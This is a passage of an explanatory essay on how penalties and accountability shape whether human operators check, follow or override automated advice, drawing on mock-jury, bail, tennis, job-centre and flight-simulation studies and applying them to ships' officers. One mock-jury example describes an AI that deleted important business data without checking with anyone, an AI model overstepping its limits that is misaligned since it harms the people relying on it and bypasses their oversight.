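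A German laboratory experiment found that delegating to a machine protected people from punishment better than delegating to another person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, gave 149 participants ten logic puzzles and let each choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm programmed to be exactly as accurate as the participants. The strangers could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on the choice and its outcome.

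Most of the adjustments were generous, so "punishment" here largely means a smaller reward. After a failure in the algorithm group, people who had relied on their own answers received about €0.85 on average, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received about €1.30. Delegating to a human made almost no difference, at €0.83 against €0.73. The first gap was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041) and the second was not, but a direct comparison of the two gaps would be stronger evidence. Participants did not seem to foresee the advantage, since they delegated to the algorithm only slightly more often than to a person, and that difference could be chance.

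*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the opposite. In four scenario studies with 1,801 people, a two-member team at a bank had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants, and nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned a human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another human, even when they imagined themselves as that human. In the study that examined why, the belief that the AI had less freedom to choose its actions accounted for a little under half of the effect.

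These results are easier to reconcile when we compare the machine's role in each study. Feier and colleagues used an algorithm that did the whole task, so everyone knew whose answers had failed. In the bank scenarios, nobody knew whether the error was the employee's or the machine's, and participants seem to have assumed that the employee could have questioned or overruled the machine. Leib and colleagues described a machine that only gave advice and left the choice to the person. A ship's officer with a decision aid is in the same position as that person, or as the bank employee if the records don't show whether the officer or the machine initiated a turn. The officer would resemble someone who had handed the puzzles to Feier and colleagues' algorithm only if the ship were steering itself.

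The studies also differed in who judged and how. Feier's judges were the people who stood to lose the bonus, and the researchers asked them only about the delegator. The bank participants had nothing at stake and had to divide a fixed number of points, so giving the AI fewer meant giving the human more. What people say about responsibility also may not predict what they will pay to punish. Leib and colleagues asked their judges to divide responsibility too, and the judges held people who had followed an AI about two points out of 100 more responsible than people who had followed a human, but punished both equally. The shift in the bank studies was several times larger, but it was also a shift in stated opinion, and nobody has shown that it would lead to heavier penalties.

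The form a jury fills in may matter as much as what the jurors believe. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of those who passed the checks assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first."

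The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, and now gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company.

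That count depends on the debatable standard that the company should have absorbed all of the AI's share. If the remaining parties' expected shares are instead scaled up in proportion, the user or victim received more than expected in 26 of 95 judgments. Even on this stricter measure, a person who thinks the machine is partly to blame may shift its share of the blame to whoever was using it. A real court would never ask for the first set of figures, so its verdict would not show the shift.

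### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

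Testing this idea requires an operator who could not realistically have prevented the harm. The radiology experiments don't meet this condition, because the radiologist had the scan, enough time to read it and the final say. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* comes closest. Its participants read about a crash involving a partly automated car and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately, so they could excuse the car without blaming the driver. They also rated how aware the driver would have been and whether the driver could have taken control in time. They still blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

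Supervision seems to attract blame as well. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, a 2021 study, found that people considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They rated everyone else connected with the system lower on both measures when the AI was supervised. The extra blame is fair if the supervisor could have stepped in. The supervisor becomes a crumple zone when supervision is mostly nominal, as it would be for a ship's master whose system gives ten seconds' warning of a collision.

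The bank studies partly fit Elish's account, since participants put extra responsibility on a human without any evidence of what that human had done. But the participants were apparently trying to work out who had been in control, and they also held the machine responsible. In the first study, participants paired with an AI assigned themselves 48 points out of 100, leaving the AI with slightly more than half. That figure doesn't fit a strong version of the theory, in which the human takes nearly all the responsibility, and the puzzle experiment points in the opposite direction. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people overestimate how much control someone had when that person was formally in charge, as a ship's master is under the law of the sea.

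Observers may make this mistake because they think too little about the machine. Douer and Meyer tested this in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. In each pair of participants, one made decisions with an automated aid while the other watched, and the researchers varied how good the aid was. When the aid is much better than the operator, the operator contributes less to the result and so bears less causal responsibility for it.

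Operators and observers gave broadly similar estimates of the human's contribution, but they differed over bad outcomes, which operators tended to blame more on the system than on their own limitations. Observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the operator's contribution. These biases could lead a manager with the power to dismiss an officer to blame the officer for an accident after the officer trusted an aid that had deserved the trust, while the officer felt that the aid had failed.

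### What physicians expect

Operators act on the blame they expect, which may differ from what they would get. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, most of them still in training, about an imaginary system that recommended drug doses. All ten worried that physicians would rely on it without thinking, which could count as negligence. One described a patient with chest pain whose physician accepts the computer's suggestion of acid reflux and misses a heart attack.

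Most of the physicians said they would disregard the system if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to additional liability. One saw little risk in using it as long as physicians kept exercising their own judgment, because if its options were bad, "you do your own thing, and then there's no harm no foul." But the mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI more harshly than one who had no AI. The physicians were imagining bad recommendations that they would be right to reject, while the jurors saw only a case in which the recommendation was good.

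The physicians were less sure about records. They already protected themselves by following institutional guidelines and documenting that they had consulted a specialist. One said having a specialist's view on file made prescribing more comfortable, even though responsibility was "still 100% on me". But several did not know whether to treat an AI like a specialist, or what a lawyer might do with a record showing they had rejected its advice. Officers on highly automated ships could face the same question, because the MASS Code calls for logs.

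Ten interviews can't show how common these views are. The interviewers avoided asking directly about the law at the start so as not to influence the answers, and some physicians may have had legal worries they never mentioned. The interviews do show that a physician can be quite confident about the safer choice and still disagree with potential jurors. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which physicians changed their practice to reduce legal risks they had misjudged.

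### From vignettes to verdicts

A vignette study changes one or two facts and keeps the rest the same, so it is much better at showing what causes a difference in judgment than at predicting verdicts. Participants in these medical studies read a short account on a screen and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or having to persuade eleven other people. Tobia and colleagues suggest that expert testimony might change the results, for instance if jurors tend to defer to experts who favour AI. The 73% who sided with the patient in the bleed case is therefore not an estimate of how often a radiologist would lose. The gap between that figure and the 50% for a shared mistake is more informative, though a real trial could narrow or widen it.

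Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can still affect what a physician's insurer pays. Those attitudes matter less directly for a ship's officer. The mock jurors judged whether a professional had met a civil duty of care, whereas the officer may most fear a criminal conviction, which requires stronger proof. In some countries, professional judges would decide the case.

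The experiments also begin after the harm has happened, so they show how others judge operators but not how operators weigh the risks beforehand. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk depends on both the chance that a decision will harm the patient and the chance of blame if it does. A physician who is confident that the AI is wrong may lower the total risk by overriding it, even though an override that harms the patient attracts more blame.

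*Augmentation or erosion?* cites the lawyer and ethicist Daniel Sokol, who says that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that list the use of AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises clinicians to be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with a reason other than that the machine made it, and to write that reason down at the time.

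## How penalties change the choice to check, follow or override

An officer who doubts the aid's advice has to consider how likely each choice is to end badly and what would happen to them if it did. A small model can illustrate how penalties affect this decision. Its numbers don't come from a real ship, and nobody has fitted it to the behaviour of ships' officers.

### The threshold for overriding

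Suppose the officer must either follow the aid or override it, and exactly one of these choices is right. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the probability that the aid is wrong, so a low *p* means high trust. Either wrong choice causes the same loss *L*. The officer also faces a penalty *F* for wrongly following the aid, or *O* for wrongly overriding it.

Following goes wrong when the aid is wrong, so its expected loss is *p*(*L* + *F*). Overriding goes wrong when the aid is right, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)(*L* + *O*). An officer who wants the smaller expected loss overrides when

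*p*(*L* + *F*) > (1 − *p*)(*L* + *O*),

which rearranges to

*p* > (*L* + *O*) / (2*L* + *F* + *O*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the amount of doubt the officer needs before overriding. It equals the loss from a wrong override divided by the combined loss from both mistakes.

With *L* fixed at 1, the threshold is 1/2 when there are no penalties, so the officer does whatever seems more likely to be right. Equal penalties of any size leave the threshold at 1/2. It is 4/8 when *F* and *O* are both 3, and 301/602 when both are 300. If the officer is punished only for a harmful override (*O* = 3, *F* = 0), the threshold rises to 4/5, or 0.8. An officer who thinks the aid is 70% likely to be wrong will then follow it anyway, accepting a 70% chance of an accident instead of the 30% chance from overriding. If the penalty falls only on following (*F* = 3, *O* = 0), the threshold drops to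 1/5, or 0.2, and the officer rejects advice that is 70% likely to be right.

The officer's trust is the same in all these cases, and only the penalties differ. The mock-jury experiments suggest that *O* is often larger than *F*, at least where the advice was conventional.

### When a check is worth making

The officer's third option is a check that always reveals whether the aid is right. Checking carries a loss of 0.1 for the time it takes and the attention it draws away from other traffic. Without penalties, an officer who puts *p* at 0.05 has an expected loss of only 0.05 from following the aid unchecked, so they don't check. With *F* and *O* both at 3, that expected loss rises to 0.05 × 4, or 0.2. The officer now checks because the loss from checking is half as large, even though they trust the aid exactly as much as before.

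The same arithmetic gives the range of doubt over which a check pays under each set of penalties:

| Penalties | Without a check, override if *p* is above | A check pays if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| *F* = 3, *O* = 3 | 0.5 | 0.025 and 0.975 |
| *F* = 0, *O* = 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.975 |
| *F* = 3, *O* = 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 and 0.9 |

Broadly, the size of the penalties affects whether officers check, and the difference between the penalties affects whether they follow or override the aid. The third row qualifies this. A check saves the officer from the mistake they were about to make, so only the penalty for that mistake gives them a reason to check. When the aid is good, officers will mostly be about to follow it, and punishing overrides gives them no new reason to check first. If a company punished overrides harshly and was lenient about harm after following,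 its officers would follow the aid more often but would not check it more.

### What fails without the assumptions

Equal penalties leave the choice unchanged only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose that wrongly following the aid would sink a fishing boat, a loss of 9, while wrongly overriding it would scrape the hull, a loss of 1. Without penalties, the officer overrides once *p* reaches 0.1, which is the right threshold. A flat penalty of 10 for either mistake raises the threshold to 11/30, about 0.37, because the officer's total losses become 19 and 11, which are much closer in proportion. Penalties proportional to the harm would keep the threshold at 0.1.

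The check in the model is also unrealistically good. If the officer has no time to check, or can only look again at a radar that shows wooden boats poorly, heavier penalties cannot produce much extra care, but unequal penalties still distort the choice. The model also leaves out any credit the officer might get for having checked, whereas mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice. Such credit makes checking more attractive, even when the check reveals nothing and only looks good in the log.

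An officer who rejects a bad turn may choose another bad one. If that happened half the time, then without penalties, overriding would be the better choice only when the probability that the aid was wrong exceeded about 0.67, instead of 0.5. Some of what looks like fear of overriding may therefore be reasonable doubt about finding a better turn.

Finally, *F* and *O* are the penalties the officer expects, adjusted for the chance of escaping them, and those expectations may be wrong. The model also assumes that the officer calculates, which a frightened or tired officer may not do. Laboratory experiments are a better guide to whether people check more when they must answer for a decision.

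### Why decision-makers can become too responsive to advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe a designer whose algorithm advises a decision-maker to take either a safe action or a risky one. In their main example, a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial (the safe action) or release them (the risky one). The judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. For example, the judge has heard the defendant answer questions, while the algorithm draws on thousands of past cases.

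The judge can make two mistakes: jailing someone who would have behaved, with a loss of *c*<sub>I</sub>, or releasing someone who goes on to offend, with a loss of *c*<sub>II</sub>. Deciding alone, the judge releases a defendant if the probability of an offence is no higher than *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>). McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal loss, Δ, which the judge bears only after making a mistake against the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant only if the probability is at or below the lower threshold of *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ). If *c*<sub>I</sub> and *c*<sub>II</sub> are equal, this is the threshold model above with *F* set to zero and *O* equal to Δ.

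In one example, the judge and the algorithm each receive a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will cause trouble if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the judge faces no personal loss, the judge should release against that advice when their own number is 0.25 or lower. With a personal loss of 3, they do so only at 0.1 or lower. These thresholds imply that, among cases where the algorithm recommends jail, overrides fall from 25% to 10% and mistakes rise from 12.5% to 17%.

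The extra mistakes happen because the judge knows something useful and doesn't act on it. The judge can use that knowledge to correct the algorithm only by overriding it. The advice is still worth having in this example, since a judge with no algorithm would be wrong in 25% of the same cases. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that any recommendation can be worse than none when the decision-maker faces very serious personal consequences and knows much more than the algorithm.

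One remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often. Another is to let the algorithm return "don't know" when it is uncertain. If decision-makers face no personal consequences for going against a neutral answer, they can use what they know in exactly the cases where the algorithm is least useful. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a well-designed system with this third answer can always do at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone.

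They also consider algorithms that show a risk score, which people may read as a recommendation. Withholding the scores near the middle removes information, which would hurt a decision-maker who is not afraid to deviate from a recommendation, but it can help one who is, because the gain from choosing freely outweighs the loss of the little information those scores carried. On a ship's bridge, though, officers would have to be able to tell "don't know" from "nothing there", because an officer who took silence for an all-clear could miss the fishing boat.

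Penalties that apply to every override, whether or not it was a mistake, have a stronger effect than penalties that depend on harm. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this case as an extension. With equal losses of *L* and a fixed penalty *d* for any override, the threshold for overriding becomes (*L* + *d*) / 2*L*. Once *d* is as large as *L*, the operator never overrides, even when certain that the advice is wrong. A penalty that depends on harm can't do this, because someone who is certain expects no harm from overriding. A company that questions officers about every departure from the aid's advice imposes a fixed penalty on overriding, though perhaps a small one.

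Following advice more often makes decisions worse only if the overrides would have been good ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Some reluctance to override might have improved decisions in that court. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly allow that a penalty for deviating may bring decisions closer to what the designer wants if the decision-maker weighs the two mistakes differently from the designer.

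### Bail judges in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened when Kentucky added recommendations to the risk predictions that judges could already consult. Court officers scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and described the case to a judge by telephone. The judge could hear whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the score, and decided within a few minutes whether the person would have to put up money to be released.

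In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk cases and did not change how officers calculated risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If recommendations work only by informing people about risk, this one should have had no effect, because it gave judges no information beyond the risk level.

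Albright made two comparisons using about 131,000 cases. One was between the change in low- and moderate-risk cases and the change in high-risk cases over the same period. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, in the cases with a recommendation, with no similar rise in the others.

The other comparison was between defendants who scored 13, just below the cut-off for high risk, and those who scored 14, just above it. The two groups were otherwise much alike. Before the law, scoring 13 instead of 14 raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, it raised the chance by 12.7 points. The recommendation accounts for the additional 6.2 points, about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail for defendants who scored 14.

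The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change may have come from judges who had not used it before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%. An abstract of an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gave a single figure of 40%.

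Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that such people are low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for releasing someone who then commits a crime. Everybody can see that mistake, whereas nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved if released. In the threshold model, the recommendation lowered *F*. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

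The study gives strong evidence that judges weren't simply learning about defendants' risk. Its evidence about what else changed is weaker, because it doesn't measure the blame that judges expected. They may have learned how the legislature wanted to balance detention against risk, and gone along with it out of respect for the law. Following the recommendation also spared them from giving a reason, a small effort that might matter in a call lasting a few minutes. Or they may have treated the recommendation as a reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, produces the same over-adherence without any outside penalty.

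Albright's direct evidence of blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that the law had forced them to release people. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail went on to kill, and the calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The paper's wording has also become more cautious. The earlier abstract referred to "reputational cover" and the April 2025 version to reduced liability, while the abstract now on the Minneapolis Fed's website mentions only changing the cost of certain decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges use these scores, lists concern for legitimacy as one of several bureaucratic and political pressures on them.

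Whatever the mechanism, judges kept a good deal of freedom. Even after a 15-percentage-point increase from a base of 31%, they still rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

In professional tennis, it is much easier to tell who was right. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. The result appeared on a screen in the stadium, so everybody saw when the umpires had been wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared the umpires' original calls in 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had been recording at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls.

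For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, umpires called 42.8% in without review and 49.0% in with it, after adjustment for differences between the matches. Among balls that landed just out, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed just in, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

The two mistakes have different consequences under review. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, the reversal normally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. These consequences work like unequal penalties, and the umpires shifted away from wrong "out" calls, which are harder to resolve. A wish to avoid being overruled doesn't seem to explain the shift on its own. Among balls within 100 mm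 of the line, review caught 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so umpires who cared only about being overruled would have had reason to call more balls out.

After a reversal, umpires' later close calls in the same match also shifted away from the mistake the crowd had just seen. The shift was about 9 points larger for each reversed "out" call than for each reversed "in" call. Almog and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence because players choose which calls to challenge.

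The evidence for the model's other effect, greater care, is weaker. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. It fell by 2.3 points for shots during rallies, which averaged 83 km/h, and barely changed for serves, which averaged 150 km/h. For the serves closest to the line, it rose by 7.3 points. Umpires may be able to look harder at a slow ball but have no time to do so with a fast one, so that on serves the pressure only moved their threshold. However, Almog and colleagues did not directly test the difference between serves and other shots, so it might not be real.

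The main result is less secure than it looks from the headline figures. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier. The gap between the change in errors just outside the line and the average change just inside it was 14.5 points, which is statistically significant (*p* = 0.034). When the researchers kept only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.152). The 4.1-point fall in wrong "out" calls closest to the line isn't significant by itself either.

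The most plausible rival explanation is that umpires learned from Hawk-Eye to correct a bias. People tend to misjudge where a fast ball bounces, and umpires had been calling too many close balls out. The gradual rise in "in" calls over the months after Hawk-Eye's introduction would fit this. But umpires who were only correcting a bias should have become more accurate on the closest serves, and they became less accurate. A leading official of the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and Hawk-Eye results played no part in umpires' evaluations for the first couple of years. If a penalty did change their calls, it was public embarrassment and an argument with a player.

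Baseball provides a partial comparison. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players appeal umpires' ball and strike calls to an automated system, which overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that the strike zone umpires actually called moved closer to the automated one than earlier trends would predict, while the consistency of their calls largely continued its existing trend. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their next decisions near that edge of the zone, but the change did not reliably last into the next game. The league also changed its definition of the strike zone that season, so the general shift could be a response to the new definition as much as to the challenges.

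A change in which errors people make can matter more than a drop in the total. In the tennis data, wrong "in" calls rose from 5.61 to 6.19 per 100 close balls, while wrong "out" calls fell from 8.28 to 6.27. This is an improvement if both mistakes matter equally. Almog and colleagues calculate that review would be worth less than a forecast based on the umpires' old habits if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times the damage of a wrong "out" call. At sea the imbalance can be far greater than four to one, since failing to notice another boat may lead to deaths, while a needless turn may delay the ship by a few minutes.

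### Job-centre clerks in Poland

The Polish government introduced a scoring system for unemployed people in 2014. A computer used 24 pieces of information to place each person in one of three groups, which determined the help they could get. A clerk could accept or reject the result. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, indicated that clerks rejected just under 1 in 100 results. Niklas writes that this was mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

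The clerks do not seem to have deferred to the system because they trusted it. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. The survey covered offices, while the override rate covers individual decisions, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Even so, this is one of the clearest field examples of people relying heavily on a system they trust little.

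The penalties were probably lopsided too. The law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's decision, and Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, called for a right of appeal. A clerk who accepted a wrong score therefore had little reason to expect trouble, while one who rejected a score might have to justify it to a supervisor. In the model, *F* would be near zero and *O* would be positive.

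There is no comparison group, so nobody can say how many scores the clerks would have rejected with lenient supervisors and the same workload. Lack of time was a more common reason than fear for accepting the scores, and it would produce the same rejection rate even if no clerk were afraid. The rate may also understate how much judgment the clerks used. They entered the answers themselves, for example by matching a person's account of their main obstacle to one of 22 options, and could have chosen a different option to get a different result. Niklas reports that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer decided, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. The government decided to scrap the system after the Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018.

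### From judges and umpires to ships' officers

These cases can't be applied directly to a ship's bridge, because the judges and clerks were in no physical danger from their own decisions. A ship's officer might drown, which makes *L* larger and reduces the effect of a given penalty. If *L* is 10 instead of 1, an override penalty of 3 raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.57. However, a large ship's crew is at little risk in a collision with a small fishing boat, so the officer's concern for their own safety protects the fishermen less than it would protect the crew of another large ship.

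Legal penalties at sea can be far heavier than anything the umpires faced. If embarrassment is enough to change how an umpire calls a ball, the prospect of prison could plausibly change how an officer treats a recommendation. But umpires are overruled in front of a crowd, often within seconds and sometimes several times in a match. Most officers will never be prosecuted over a machine's advice, and they may hardly think about it with two minutes to decide. Knowing that the ship's master will ask about the turn soon afterwards may influence them more than the risk of prosecution.

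Kentucky's judges had a recommendation from the legislature, which writes the law. The maker of a collision-avoidance aid has no such authority, and the watchkeeping code holds the officer primarily responsible whatever the aid advises. Following the aid may therefore give officers less protection from blame than the judges had, unless the company's procedures or the master's standing orders tell officers to use it. Its advice then has the backing of people who can dismiss them.

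The tennis study also differs from work on a ship's bridge because umpires made their calls before the machine produced its result, so they had no advice to follow or override. The study is relevant to how people choose between errors when being caught making one causes more trouble than being caught making the other. An officer would be in a similar position if the company reviewed the ship's logs after each voyage and asked about every rejected recommendation, but never about the ones the officer had followed without looking out of the window.

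## Laboratory experiments on accountability and automation bias

In Kentucky and on the tennis tour, researchers had to estimate the effect of a rule change from imperfect comparisons. Laboratory experimenters can decide at random who will have to explain their decisions. They can also plant mistakes in the aid, so they know exactly which advice a participant should have rejected. But laboratory experiments are less realistic, because a participant's mistake can't lead to a drowning or the loss of a licence.

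### The student flight simulations

The best-known experiments come from the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who worked with NASA in the 1990s on the errors people make with cockpit automation. In the task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, students sat at a screen divided into four. In one quarter they used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. In two others they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid in the last quarter announced these events and recommended a response.

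One of the studies in the report measured how an automated aid affected the performance of 80 students, half of whom flew without it, and did not examine accountability. The eight flights took just over an hour in total and included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions about another six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

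Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who flew without it.

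Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors very well. The aid was right about 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated its accuracy at about 82%. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Tracking the target kept them busy, and pressing the button the aid named was easier than looking at the gauge first.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then used the same kind of task to test accountability, and published the fullest report in 2000. They held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses. Both groups made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable for anything. Students held accountable for a narrower goal, such as response speed or tracking, showed no such reduction in errors.

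That last result makes sense if accountability directs people's attention to whatever they expect to be asked about. A student who expects questions about tracking has a reason to watch the target and neglect the gauges. Similarly, a shipping company that questions its officers mainly about late arrivals and fuel would give them a reason to focus on the schedule, and perhaps to accept the aid's first suggestion so they can get back to it.

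### The pilots who felt accountable

Students may have little reason to care about a simulated flight, so the researchers ran a parallel experiment with commercial pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) summarised both experiments in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. In both groups, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) described the results similarly in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

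These summaries overstate how closely the pilots' results matched the students'. The pilots flew simulated flights in a modern cockpit, where they could make both kinds of error, and the researchers imposed accountability on some of them. This had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found a difference only when they regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, regardless of their original group.

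The second finding is a correlation because the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable. Random assignment makes two groups of pilots alike, on average, in everything except what the experimenter does to them. Regrouping the pilots by how accountable they felt loses that advantage. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and also check the instruments, without either causing the other. Or the checking may have affected the reported feeling, if pilots who remembered flying carefully were more willing to say they had felt accountable. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing that the planned one had failed, and trying several ways of dividing a small group increases the chance of finding a difference by luck.

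Imposed accountability had no detectable effect on the airline pilots, though this doesn't prove that the effect was zero. Pilots already answer to a captain or an employer, and to the authority that licenses them, so having to answer to one more person may have added little. If so, the students' improvement shows the effect of accountability on people who previously answered to nobody, whereas a ship's officer already answers to someone.

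The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that were absent. Such false memories make it harder to hold people accountable for how they reach decisions. An officer who changed course on the aid's advice might sincerely tell an inquiry that the radar had confirmed it, based on a false memory formed afterwards.

### A poor aid and a computer partner

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied the aid's reliability as well as accountability. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat-identification task in which they searched a display with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. In real combat, errors in this task can mean firing on one's own side or missing an enemy. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared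 among students whom the researchers held accountable.

This suggests that accountability matters most when the aid is least reliable. But each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so a few unusually careful people could have affected the result. The accountable students may also have improved either by searching the display more closely or by ignoring an aid that was wrong two times in five. On a ship, closer searching would still help an officer who had a reliable aid, but a habit of ignoring the aid would make that officer do worse.

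The earlier experimenters had usually been in the room, posing as authority figures. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried to remove that influence. Forty students each ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes alongside a second hospital run by a computer agent. They could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons, and the agent lent staff back about as generously as they did. Half the students read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards "to justify your strategies". Wilkins told the others that a hard drive had failed and the computer was not collecting data, and left the unplugged drive where they could see it.

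| Average per student | Expected an interview | Told no data was collected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated by the student | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in the total is not (*p* = 0.337). Students who expected an interview were more generous to the agent and scored somewhat lower themselves, but the two hospitals' combined performance did not clearly improve. These students may have guessed that an interviewer would approve of sharing. They showed little sign of thinking harder, since they rated their mental effort and workload about the same as the others did and felt no better prepared to justify their decisions.

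The comparison also mixes the effect of being watched with the effect of having to explain oneself. One group expected to explain what it had done, while the other believed that nobody would ever see its play. Openly recording the second group without interviewing it would have separated the two effects. Ships' officers may soon be watched without having to explain themselves, if companies keep logs of every recommendation and seldom read them. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) published the experiment in a journal as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, limiting the claim in the title to the extra sharing.

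### Telling people that they are responsible

A simpler approach is to remind people that the decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with an imperfect AI dashboard that helped participants shortlist job applicants. One group received only general information about the system. A second group also learned that the system could make errors, and a third also learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how thoroughly participants checked the dashboard's recommendations against the applicants' data.

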